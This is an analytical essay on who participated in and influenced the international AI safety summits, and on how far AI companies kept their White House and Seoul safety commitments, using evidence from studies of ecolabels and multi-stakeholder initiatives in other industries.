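Bletchley's second day had a separate guest list. Sunak first met a small group of governments and international bodies, as The National (2023) reported, and then held a session that included companies. Clifford told MPs that the government had invited nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, could attend a parallel meeting, but China did not join the leaders' session on testing. Clifford explained that Chinese and Western AI companies served different markets and that the leaders' session involved security cooperation.

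At least one civil-society representative, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, spoke to the leaders and executives for a few minutes that day. She warned them about the power of a small number of companies, according to the institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023). The chair's statement that the UK government published afterwards does not mention concentrated power, and it names the participating countries and companies but no civil-society organisation.

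The New Delhi summit had far more visitors but gave civil society less access to leaders. Hickok and colleagues reported that the organisers did not let civil society attend on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues had helped run a side event for more than 400 people that week, so they had reason to want such events better connected to the main summit. Security may explain why the organisers wanted a smaller audience that day, but not why they admitted chief executives and kept campaigners out.

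The programme had the same imbalance. Company heads had a "CEO Roundtable" and a place in the "Leaders' Plenary", while Gupta found no equivalent for trade unions, human-rights groups or marginalised communities. Alanoca and Okolo add that the organisers put the summit's only all-women panel, where Nelson and the journalist Karen Hao criticised corporate influence, in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

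### Who could change the text

Governments negotiated the Bletchley Declaration, and Clifford declined to tell MPs what they had argued about. The governments published the declaration on the first day of the summit, when academics and campaigners were only beginning their discussions, so anything these participants said at the roundtables probably came too late to affect it.

Academics did get to write a different document, a report on the state of AI science that the 28 countries at Bletchley agreed to commission under Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian researcher. Clifford said governments had been asked to nominate experts without large commercial interests. This gave independent scientists control over a text, but the British government ruled out policy recommendations, so they could describe a danger but not propose what companies should have to do about it.

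The leaders' session on testing shows why exact wording matters. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models, Clifford replied that in the day-two statement they had agreed to access for tests of extreme national-security risks. The published statement contains no such promise. Clifford did say that the agreement was not binding, that companies could withdraw from it, and that three leading companies had separately agreed to provide access earlier in 2023. But anyone who relied on his description would have wrongly believed that the other developers had promised access in the statement. An outsider who saw a draft in advance could have asked for that promise to be included.

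Companies have more influence over texts they sign themselves. As Davies pointed out after Seoul, firms in a voluntary system hold the leverage "because they can simply decide to walk away". A host that wants their signatures has to offer wording they will accept. Civil-society groups cannot make a comparable threat, because the host does not need their signatures.

Governments can also refuse to sign a declaration, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. At New Delhi, Hickok and colleagues found that the academic and civil-society discussions had little connection to decisions on the official outcome. They describe a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite civil society to speak on panels but exclude it from decisions. No summit has had a standard procedure for collecting outside contributions and explaining how it used them, so even a group whose idea appeared in a declaration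 would struggle to prove that it had influenced the text.

### A UN commission and a summit in Dublin

The problem seems to extend beyond the hosts of the summit series. In July 2026, the United Nations launched the AI for Good Global Commission at a meeting in Geneva. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It has no members from civil society or academia, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Critics protested in an open letter to Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency behind the event.

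The founders gave the commission a practical mandate to expand access, build trust and narrow digital divides, and modelled it on a commission that promotes broadband. Company executives are useful for such work because they can provide equipment and money. Because the commission can't make rules, their conflict of interest is less serious than it would be in a body that wrote safety standards. They still have a conflict, since Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft sell the chips and computing services that wider access to AI requires. Civil-society groups attended the Geneva meeting but, once again, were absent from the smaller body.

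Ireland scheduled its International AI Summit for 14 October 2026 in Dublin, as a centrepiece of its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. The government expected about 1,500 invited guests and had not published their names. Carolan (2026) analysed the agenda a few days beforehand in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*. Companies and business groups held 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82 per cent). Of the other eight, seven went to European commissioners and members of the Irish government, and one to a trade unionist. The agenda listed no academics or civil-society organisations.

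Public complaints from unions in July led the organisers to add the trade unionist, but only in a ten-minute slot shared with an employers' group. A panel on AI in health had three pharmaceutical companies and an Irish biotechnology firm, but no patients or health authorities.

The Dublin summit's official purpose helps to explain its agenda. It took place while the EU was trying to simplify digital regulation and make European business more competitive, and Ireland was chairing the final negotiations on the simplification package. Ireland also depends heavily on the technology industry, since Microsoft and Apple paid about 40 per cent of its corporate tax in 2025. A government may reasonably hold a business conference, but there is a risk that officials negotiating rules for AI companies will hear almost entirely from those companies at an event their own government organised.

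### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Outsiders do not agree on what a safety summit should discuss. Many of the groups that criticised Bletchley wanted it to address harms AI was already causing, while its organisers prioritised dangers that more capable models might bring, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reported that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, told delegates he worried about technical progress outpacing the ability to protect society. He admitted that no one in the room knew for certain what the next models could do. Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. On this view, governments should prepare early because they may not get a second chance.

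Abeba Birhane, then an adviser at the Mozilla Foundation, argued at a separate forum that claims about extinction had no scientific basis and helped developers evade responsibility for concrete harms. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology made the more limited objection that a narrow focus on long-term dangers could distract policymakers from urgent ones. Her objection holds even if catastrophic risk is real, as long as time and political attention are scarce.

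Some participants thought the disagreement was exaggerated. Mian told MPs that the supposed split between civil-society groups concerned with the present and technical organisations concerned with extinction was "massively oversold". The Royal Academy of Engineering and three other British academies called for action on both immediate harms and existential risk. At Seoul, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute said that summits should discuss every kind of risk.

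Both camps can support independent testing, access for outside researchers and legal power to stop an unsafe product, because these measures would help against both discrimination and misuse by terrorists. The invited groups at Bletchley argued that institutions built for today's harms would lay the groundwork for dealing with later ones. But this does not work for every danger. A regulator that can detect bias in a hiring tool may not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and it may lack the security clearance to find out. A host with only two days of ministers' time still has to choose which dangers to put on the agenda.

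### Did wider attendance push safety off the agenda?

The summits with the smallest guest lists produced the texts most directly concerned with severe risks, and safety lost its central place as attendance grew. People who want broader participation have to explain this pattern.

| Summit | Attendance | Main theme | What companies agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | About 150, by invitation | Risks from frontier AI | The importance of collaborating on safety tests |
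| Seoul | 50 governments and organisations on the official list | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris | Over 1,000, with restricted access to the main summit | AI in the public interest | No new joint safety commitments |
| New Delhi | 600,000 recorded, open to the public | "Impact" | Usage findings and tests in more languages |

Breadth could plausibly have caused this. More participants bring more topics, and a programme with hundreds of events can draw attention away from a difficult negotiation about dangerous models. Some of Bletchley's critics also asked governments to spend less time on catastrophic risk, so a host that preferred to talk about investment could present a broader agenda as a response to them, even if it ignored their demand for regulation.

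However, the details don't fit this explanation well. The agenda broadened between Bletchley and Seoul, while the number of academic and civil-society organisations fell from 46 to nine. Cantwell-Corn still welcomed the wider discussion of known harms at Seoul, so a host can broaden the topics without admitting more outsiders. Companies also made their most detailed promises on severe risk at Seoul, even though its agenda was broader than Bletchley's.

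The topics that replaced safety also suggest that campaigners did not divert the summits, because their own concerns, such as workers' rights, discrimination and binding regulation, did not take over. Leaders at Paris attacked regulation and announced investment, and the New Delhi programme emphasised growth and productivity. Alanoca and Okolo conclude that the summits moved away from both governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. Okolo had signed the civil-society statement at Bletchley, so she is not a neutral judge, but the company announcements at both summits support her account. Not all outsiders welcomed the change, and the Future of Life Institute objected that loss of control had been dropped from the New Delhi outcome.

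Politics offers a simpler explanation for much of the shift. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. President Macron had secured promises of €109 billion in private investment. Computer Weekly reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also promised to cut red tape. The summit's larger audience is not needed to explain these leaders' positions on regulation. As the first host from the Global South, India had its own reasons to emphasise access to AI and investment.

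Four summits are too few to separate these causes, especially since attendance, hosts and the American government all changed within 15 months. The Dublin programme at least shows that excluding most outsiders does not guarantee attention to severe risks. Carolan found that the event was invitation-only and dominated by companies, and that its official purpose was tied to competitiveness.

The case for a small meeting is strongest when the work involves secrets. Governments and developers can't plan tests for biological weapons in front of thousands of visitors, and Clifford had a good reason to limit that discussion to countries with close security ties. But a few independent experts with clearance could have taken part, and the government could have published the wording of any promise for others to examine, without a larger summit or a broader agenda.

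## Whether companies kept their safety commitments

Researchers have checked AI companies' safety commitments mainly by looking for evidence that the companies did what they had promised, or by reading the companies' later policies to see what those would require them to do. Both groups found large gaps, but they could rarely prove that a company had broken a promise.

On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of frontier AI, and six leading companies released their safety policies at its request. *AI Safety Policies*, a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, found that the companies did not meet the government's standard. This did not break a commitment, because the companies had not promised to follow the 42 practices.

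### The White House commitments

To check whether companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments, Wang and colleagues answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

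The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had about five months to publish anything. Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
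| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent for protecting model weights. This differs from the results table because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has full marks in the table but counts as a zero in the abstract. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

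A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could score zero on securing model weights because it leaves them unguarded, because it guards them well but doesn't say so publicly, or because it trains few models and has little to guard.

The scores can also be too generous. Half the companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

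Publishing nothing counts more against a company under the commitment on public reporting, because there the companies had promised to publish. The researchers found published safety evaluations for the main model of only five companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The missing evaluations from the other 11 are the study's best evidence of broken promises. Some of those 11 may not have broken their promise, though, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than a company's existing best, and they may not have released one.

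The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. If so, some of the highest scores reflect things that companies were already doing. All 16 companies earned a point on only two of the 30 questions. They had all joined a forum for sharing information, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and they all reported their models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise their models.

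### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments deal more directly with severe risks. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how they would assess and limit such risks. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, much of which repeats the White House commitments. In the text published by the UK government, eight numbered clauses follow this list.

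| Clause | What the company undertakes | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess before and during training, and whether to consider outside evaluations |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and monitor how close its models are | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
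| IV | Follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model | Whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep to clauses I–V and assign people and resources to them | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | Tell the public how it is implementing clauses I–VI | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
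| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether outsiders are involved at all |

Clause IV attracted the most attention. In it, companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, and the UK government highlighted this promise when it announced the commitments.

Clause VIII covers the participation of academics and civil society. It requires a company only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company that consults nobody could comply by saying so.

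The introduction to the text weakens all eight clauses. Because the science is still developing, it allows companies to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" if they publicly explain why. Some flexibility is sensible, because a test designed in 2024 may be useless for a model built in 2026. But the text does not distinguish between a change of method and a weakening of the commitment itself.

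### Who published a safety framework

Publishing a document by a fixed date is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed the commitments three days before the deadline: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American firm Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

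The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracked the Seoul commitments, said nine days after the deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of their commitments. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had published a framework, so the group's test required more than publishing one.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. An early copy of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published frameworks, including one from xAI that was still a draft. By December 2025, xAI had replaced its draft and Nvidia had published a framework, bringing the total to 12 of 20 signatories, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table uses the classification on METR's list.

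| Signatories | Safety framework | Other document | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10 | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 4 (Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) |
| Four that joined in February 2025 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) | 0 | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that all eight of the others failed to honour their commitment. That is a little harsh on IBM, which summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025, METR (2025) described both documents as responses to Seoul that were similar to frameworks for severe risks, but did not list them as such frameworks. A company whose models had fallen well behind the leaders might also argue that it no longer had any frontier AI to write about.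 Mistral and Zhipu would find that harder to argue while they present themselves as leading developers.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, shows the danger of relying on what companies report about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that Z.ai had published a framework and was implementing it. METR's list a few weeks later did not include one from Z.ai. The next edition of the institute's ratings, *AI Safety Index* (2026), also found none at Z.ai or Mistral in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. At least two signatories had therefore still not published a framework, the simplest commitment in the text, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

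### What the frameworks oblige companies to do

A company can publish a framework on time without promising much in it. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

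To see whether higher scores were realistic, the researchers imagined a company that adopted its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion. It would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
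| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for decision-making, which requires no scientific breakthrough. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or ask its internal auditors to check safety decisions, as companies in other industries do. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's post in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The low scores on measuring risk are more excusable, because researchers are still working out how to estimate the chance that a model will help someone to cause a catastrophe.

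The percentages measure how closely documents match SaferAI's view of good risk management, not how many promises companies kept, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and scoring required judgement. They took their standard from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the new study. A different group could reasonably have chosen other criteria or weights. But the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can challenge individual scores.

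Their findings on vague language depend less on the scoring. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps, including pausing development. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition, and several companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. If every company does that, they can all become less cautious together without any exceeding its own limits.

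This vagueness has a practical effect in Clause IV of the Seoul text, which allows a company to continue with a risky model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". For example, a company's framework might call a model intolerable if it gives "severe" help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. In a trial, amateurs with the model might complete 60 per cent of the steps in a test procedure, compared with 40 per cent for amateurs with only a search engine. The company could then add a filter that blocks most dangerous questions, decide that the remaining risk is tolerable and release the model.

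To prove a breach, a critic would first have to show that a gain of 20 percentage points is severe, but the framework sets no numerical threshold, so the company can call the gain moderate. The critic would next have to show that the filter leaves too much risk, but the company ran the tests, and clause VII lets it withhold the results if publishing them would be dangerous. Even with all the results, showing that the risk was too high would not be enough, because the company promised to proceed only if it *assessed* the risk as tolerable, and an honest mistake would not break that promise.

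A framework that set the limit at 20 points and required an outsider to run the trial would remove most of these difficulties. Without such details, careful and reckless companies can make the same claim of compliance.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Disputes about timing can be as hard to settle as disputes about risk. On 25 March 2025 Google released an "experimental" version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published the card about three weeks later. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

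The parliamentarians objected that the public could not see the safety evidence when the model came out, while Google said it had done the testing. Clause I requires an assessment before deployment, and clause VII requires transparency but sets no date for it. If Google finished its tests before 25 March, it could publish the results weeks later and still comply with the wording. The letter's signatories had a good argument that publishing late defeats the purpose of transparency, since people are already using the model by then.

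The text also does not define "deploying", which matters for models a company uses internally before it sells them. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. OpenAI said these tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. That order is acceptable if deployment means public release, but if it includes giving a model to much of the company's staff, the outside results came too late to inform the decision to deploy, although OpenAI may have relied on its own tests.

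### Changes to the promise to pause

Companies have also revised their frameworks, sometimes removing the most demanding promises. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision can suggest that a company takes the document seriously, but it also means that anyone checking Anthropic's conduct has to establish which version applied at the time.

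Version 3.0, of February 2026, made the most disputed change. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing model development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, it dropped that commitment and cited collective action problems, which arise when an action would benefit everyone if all took it but harms anyone who takes it alone. If one cautious company pauses while its competitors continue, less careful developers may still produce equally dangerous models, and the cautious company loses money and influence.

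This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already knew it had rivals when it made the original promise in 2023, and an unconditional pause is most useful when rivals are pushing a company to continue. METR had helped Anthropic develop the first version. Its policy director described the change as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that giving up clear thresholds could produce a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single step causes alarm.

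Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The index's grades are expert judgements. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public information, and decided for themselves how to weight them. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and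 let customers add their own safeguards. These objections apply more to the grades than to the changes in the pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

It is harder to say whether the changes broke the Seoul commitments. Under clause IV, signatories still promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic could argue that the introduction allows its approach to clause IV to change and that it gave its reasons publicly, as the text requires. On that reading, a company can remove the most valuable part of its promise and still comply. Another reading is that companies may change their methods but must keep the duty to stop, which fits better with how the British government presented the commitments in 2024. The text does not name anyone to decide which reading is correct.

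By the definitions of safety washing, this looks more like a commitment abandoned under pressure than a false claim. Anthropic made the change openly, and an honest conditional promise may be better than an unconditional one the company no longer expects to keep. But the companies received public credit in May 2024 for agreeing to stop in the extreme case, and they did not have to give it up when they changed their policies.

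### Evidence that commitments changed behaviour

The best evidence in favour of the Seoul commitments is the safety frameworks that companies published. When companies signed in May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were generally thought to have such plans, as the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time. Nine more companies have since published one. By March 2025, weeks after the deadline, METR could compare policies from companies such as Naver, Meta and G42. So many companies would probably not have written the same type of document within a year if governments had not asked for it.

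Companies had other reasons besides the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, especially the later versions. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute noted that companies were publishing fuller ones as legal deadlines approached. The voluntary frameworks may have contributed to these laws by giving legislators a model to copy.

The Seoul text may also have influenced companies that did not sign it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these strongly resembled the Seoul commitments, with similar promises on transparency and testing for severe threats. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers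 had published results from risk evaluations.

Some companies have also taken precautions that their frameworks called for. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in its policy, so it strengthened the protection of the model's weights and its defences against misuse. This is how a safety framework is supposed to work, and the measures are difficult to dismiss as publicity because they required real engineering.

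In the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and restricted access to it because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of such flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. The restriction meant giving up sales of Anthropic's most capable product. The company also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic could have improved its reputation for safety at less expense, which suggests that reputation was not its only motive.

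These decisions count against the view that company safety policies are all for show, but they are weaker evidence that the commitments caused the caution. Anthropic had other reasons to restrict Mythos, including the damage to its customers and its own legal position if criminals had used the model. It also restricted Mythos in the same half-year in which it weakened its written commitment by dropping its promise to pause. Companies sometimes hold back products without having made any summit promise. In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people after users found problems with the results.

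Governments have also started to restrict dangerous models, which makes it harder to tell which restrictions are voluntary. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with additional safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that each proposal depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. None of the companies had committed to going first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause. They are therefore closer to a request for an international agreement than to the promise in clause IV, which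 each company made on its own behalf.

### Whether company influence caused the weakness

Companies could have refused to sign either the White House or the Seoul commitments. This leverage may explain the vague wording and the missing checks, but the studies cannot establish that because none of them has a comparison group. A test would need similar commitments from similar companies, some drafted with academics and civil-society groups who could influence the wording and some drafted without them. Comparing the White House and Seoul commitments would not isolate the effect of outsiders, because both were voluntary texts that governments wanted companies to sign.

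Other causes could have produced the same weaknesses. Nobody in 2024 knew how to express the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack as a reliable number, so academics might have written "severe" too. Competition would have put pressure on Anthropic's promise to pause no matter who drafted it. Governments could have insisted on public reports without inviting anyone else.

Some of the weaknesses are harder to blame on difficult science. Companies could have named a risk officer, set a date for publishing a model card or said who would judge a disputed change without better tests. Each of these details would have made a company easier to hold to its word, so companies had a reason to leave them out. The omissions are consistent with company influence, but showing that influence caused them would require evidence of who proposed and who resisted particular wording.

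## What outside participation changed in other industries

There are too few cases in AI to compare promises made with and without outsiders, but other industries have had voluntary schemes for decades. Companies run some, outsiders run others, and in some the two share control.

Outsiders might improve such a scheme by getting stricter rules written, making companies follow the rules more closely, or reducing the harm that the rules address. One improvement does not guarantee the next. For example, a paint-labelling scheme could ban a toxic solvent but never have factories inspected, or it could set a limit so high that every factory complies without using less solvent.

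The evidence is strongest that outside participation leads to stricter rules, at least where outsiders run the scheme themselves. It also suggests that giving outsiders seats on a board is not enough to ensure compliance. The most direct measurements of harm come from a programme that chemical companies ran by themselves, and its members did not reduce pollution faster than other companies.

### Stricter rules

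An ecolabel marks a product as less damaging to the environment than its rivals. Few buyers know what a given label requires, so a lax label can win a company as much goodwill as a strict one. In *The institutional design of ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017) asked whether a label's strictness depends on its sponsor, the organisation that runs it and sets its rules.

The study started with a directory of 436 labels and kept the 352 that were based in developed countries, still operating and possible to contact. For 189 of these, it had complete answers, from the directory's survey or its own, about whether the label had each of seven rules. It classed trade associations as industry sponsors, and environmental groups and standard-setting bodies with no industry affiliation as independent sponsors.

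| Rule | Industry (41 labels) | Government (31) | Independent (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply specific performance data | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| The sponsor assesses the label's environmental or social impact | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| Products must improve over time | 44% | 61% | 62% |
| A third party carries out continuing audits | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| A third party certifies the product | 54% | 55% | 68% |
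| Companies report how they will correct failures | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| Companies publish their assessments or audits | 24% | 36% | 38% |

Independent labels were stricter than industry labels on impact assessment, improvement over time, audits and certification, all by statistically significant margins. Government labels were clearly stricter than industry labels only on impact assessment. Darnall and colleagues rank independent sponsors above governments, but no difference between those two groups was significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

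Industry sponsors were the most likely to ask for performance data. A company risks little by reporting data that only its own trade association sees, and only a quarter of industry labels required publication. Labels from independent sponsors were not much more likely to require it, and the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the pattern to the sponsors' different incentives. A trade association depends on fees from its members, who want a label they can all earn. An environmental group could lose its donors if its label proved meaningless. Governments want cleaner products but also like to report a large number of participants, so they have the same mixed motives as a summit host collecting signatures.

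The labels' own managers answered the survey, which asked only whether a rule existed, not how demanding it was. On correcting failures, a label that only recommended reports counted the same as one that required them. Industry labels were also less likely to respond. Darnall and colleagues suspect that the labels that did not respond had weaker rules, which would make the true gap wider, but they could not check.

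The independent sponsors in this study wrote the rules and could refuse the label to a company that disliked them. The study therefore provides little evidence about a trade association that invites an environmental group to comment on its draft. Darnall and colleagues also warn that some independent sponsors may depend on industry money.

### Compliance under shared control

Schemes in which companies and outsiders govern together are closer to what many critics of the AI summits want. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 of these multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs). It was published by MSI Integrity, a human-rights organisation that began as a project at Harvard Law School. Each initiative had more than one stakeholder group on its main decision-making body, set standards for its members, operated in more than one country and affected human rights. Most covered farming, forestry, mining,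 energy or consumer goods. Only the Global Network Initiative was specific to technology.

Nearly all the initiatives that disclosed their board members had both companies and civil society on their boards. Only 13 per cent included members of the affected population, such as farm workers or people living near a mine, and these people never held a majority. Civil-society groups did not necessarily represent them either. MSI Integrity says most of the groups taking part were large international organisations or institutes based in capital cities, and few saw representing communities as their role.

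The civil-society members also had trouble getting reforms adopted. Reforms usually needed a majority or a consensus, so the members had to agree among themselves and then win over some of the companies. They also had less money and fewer technical staff, and opponents could wear them down by prolonging the process.

The resulting rules were often vague. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives that MSI Integrity examined closely, more than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Sharing control with outsiders therefore did not reliably produce rules as strict as those Darnall and colleagues found where independent sponsors had full control.

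Monitoring was weaker still, and most initiatives did not require any unannounced inspections. MSI Integrity read the monitoring procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives, and none dealt with the full range of problems that people face when they report abuse, such as reprisals or an inspector who does not speak their language. Only half of the initiatives that monitored compliance published their reports online. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled. A company could also delay the outcome by disputing a finding, or leave the initiative.

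People who had suffered harm got little help. Almost a third of the initiatives had no procedure for hearing their complaints. Of the 27 that had one, seven published the outcomes of individual complaints, and three required anyone deciding on a remedy to consult the people harmed.

MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed as a way to protect human rights and that governments should regulate instead. It still thought they were useful for building trust, learning and trying out ideas.

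The conclusion is stronger than the evidence in one respect. The review had no comparison group of schemes that companies ran alone, so it could not show whether an initiative with poor inspections still caught more abuse than a trade association would. MSI Integrity also relied mainly on public documents, because it held that a scheme offering assurances to the public should publish enough for the public to test them. The review could therefore miss confidential checks, as could the scoring of the White House commitments. However, MSI Integrity invited all 40 initiatives to review its data, and some responded with unpublished information.

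One of several responses came from Bennett Freeman, who had helped found or govern four of the initiatives, including the Global Network Initiative. In *Time to Bury MSIs?*, published by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, he argued that the founders had meant to supplement governments, not replace them, and that each initiative had a narrower purpose than its critics assumed. The Global Network Initiative, for instance, covers how companies respond to government demands for censorship and surveillance, but not how the companies themselves use customers' data.

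Freeman conceded that the Fair Labor Association had suffered from having no trade unions on its board, and that direct benefits were hard to demonstrate for any of the four initiatives. He defended them by a different standard but did not dispute the findings about inspections and complaints. Judy Gearhart, another contributor, objected in *MSIs and the Search to Cure the Global Governance Gap* that the review should have distinguished more between types of initiative, such as those that police suppliers and those that deal with how governments behave, though she agreed that most fell short of good governance.

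Some critics blame how companies and outsiders shared power more than the idea of sharing it. *Be wary of the foxes*, a commentary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes initiatives where industry has too many seats, standards are weak and sanctions are rarely used. Companies can then control the outcome and improve their reputations. MSI Integrity points to a different model, in which workers design the scheme and can legally enforce its standards, but it did not test whether that model works better.

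### Less harm

MSI Integrity found that only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect. Many of the others cited their growth instead, such as the number of factories audited. The academic systematic reviews that MSI Integrity consulted found sparse and limited benefits, often confined to particular places.

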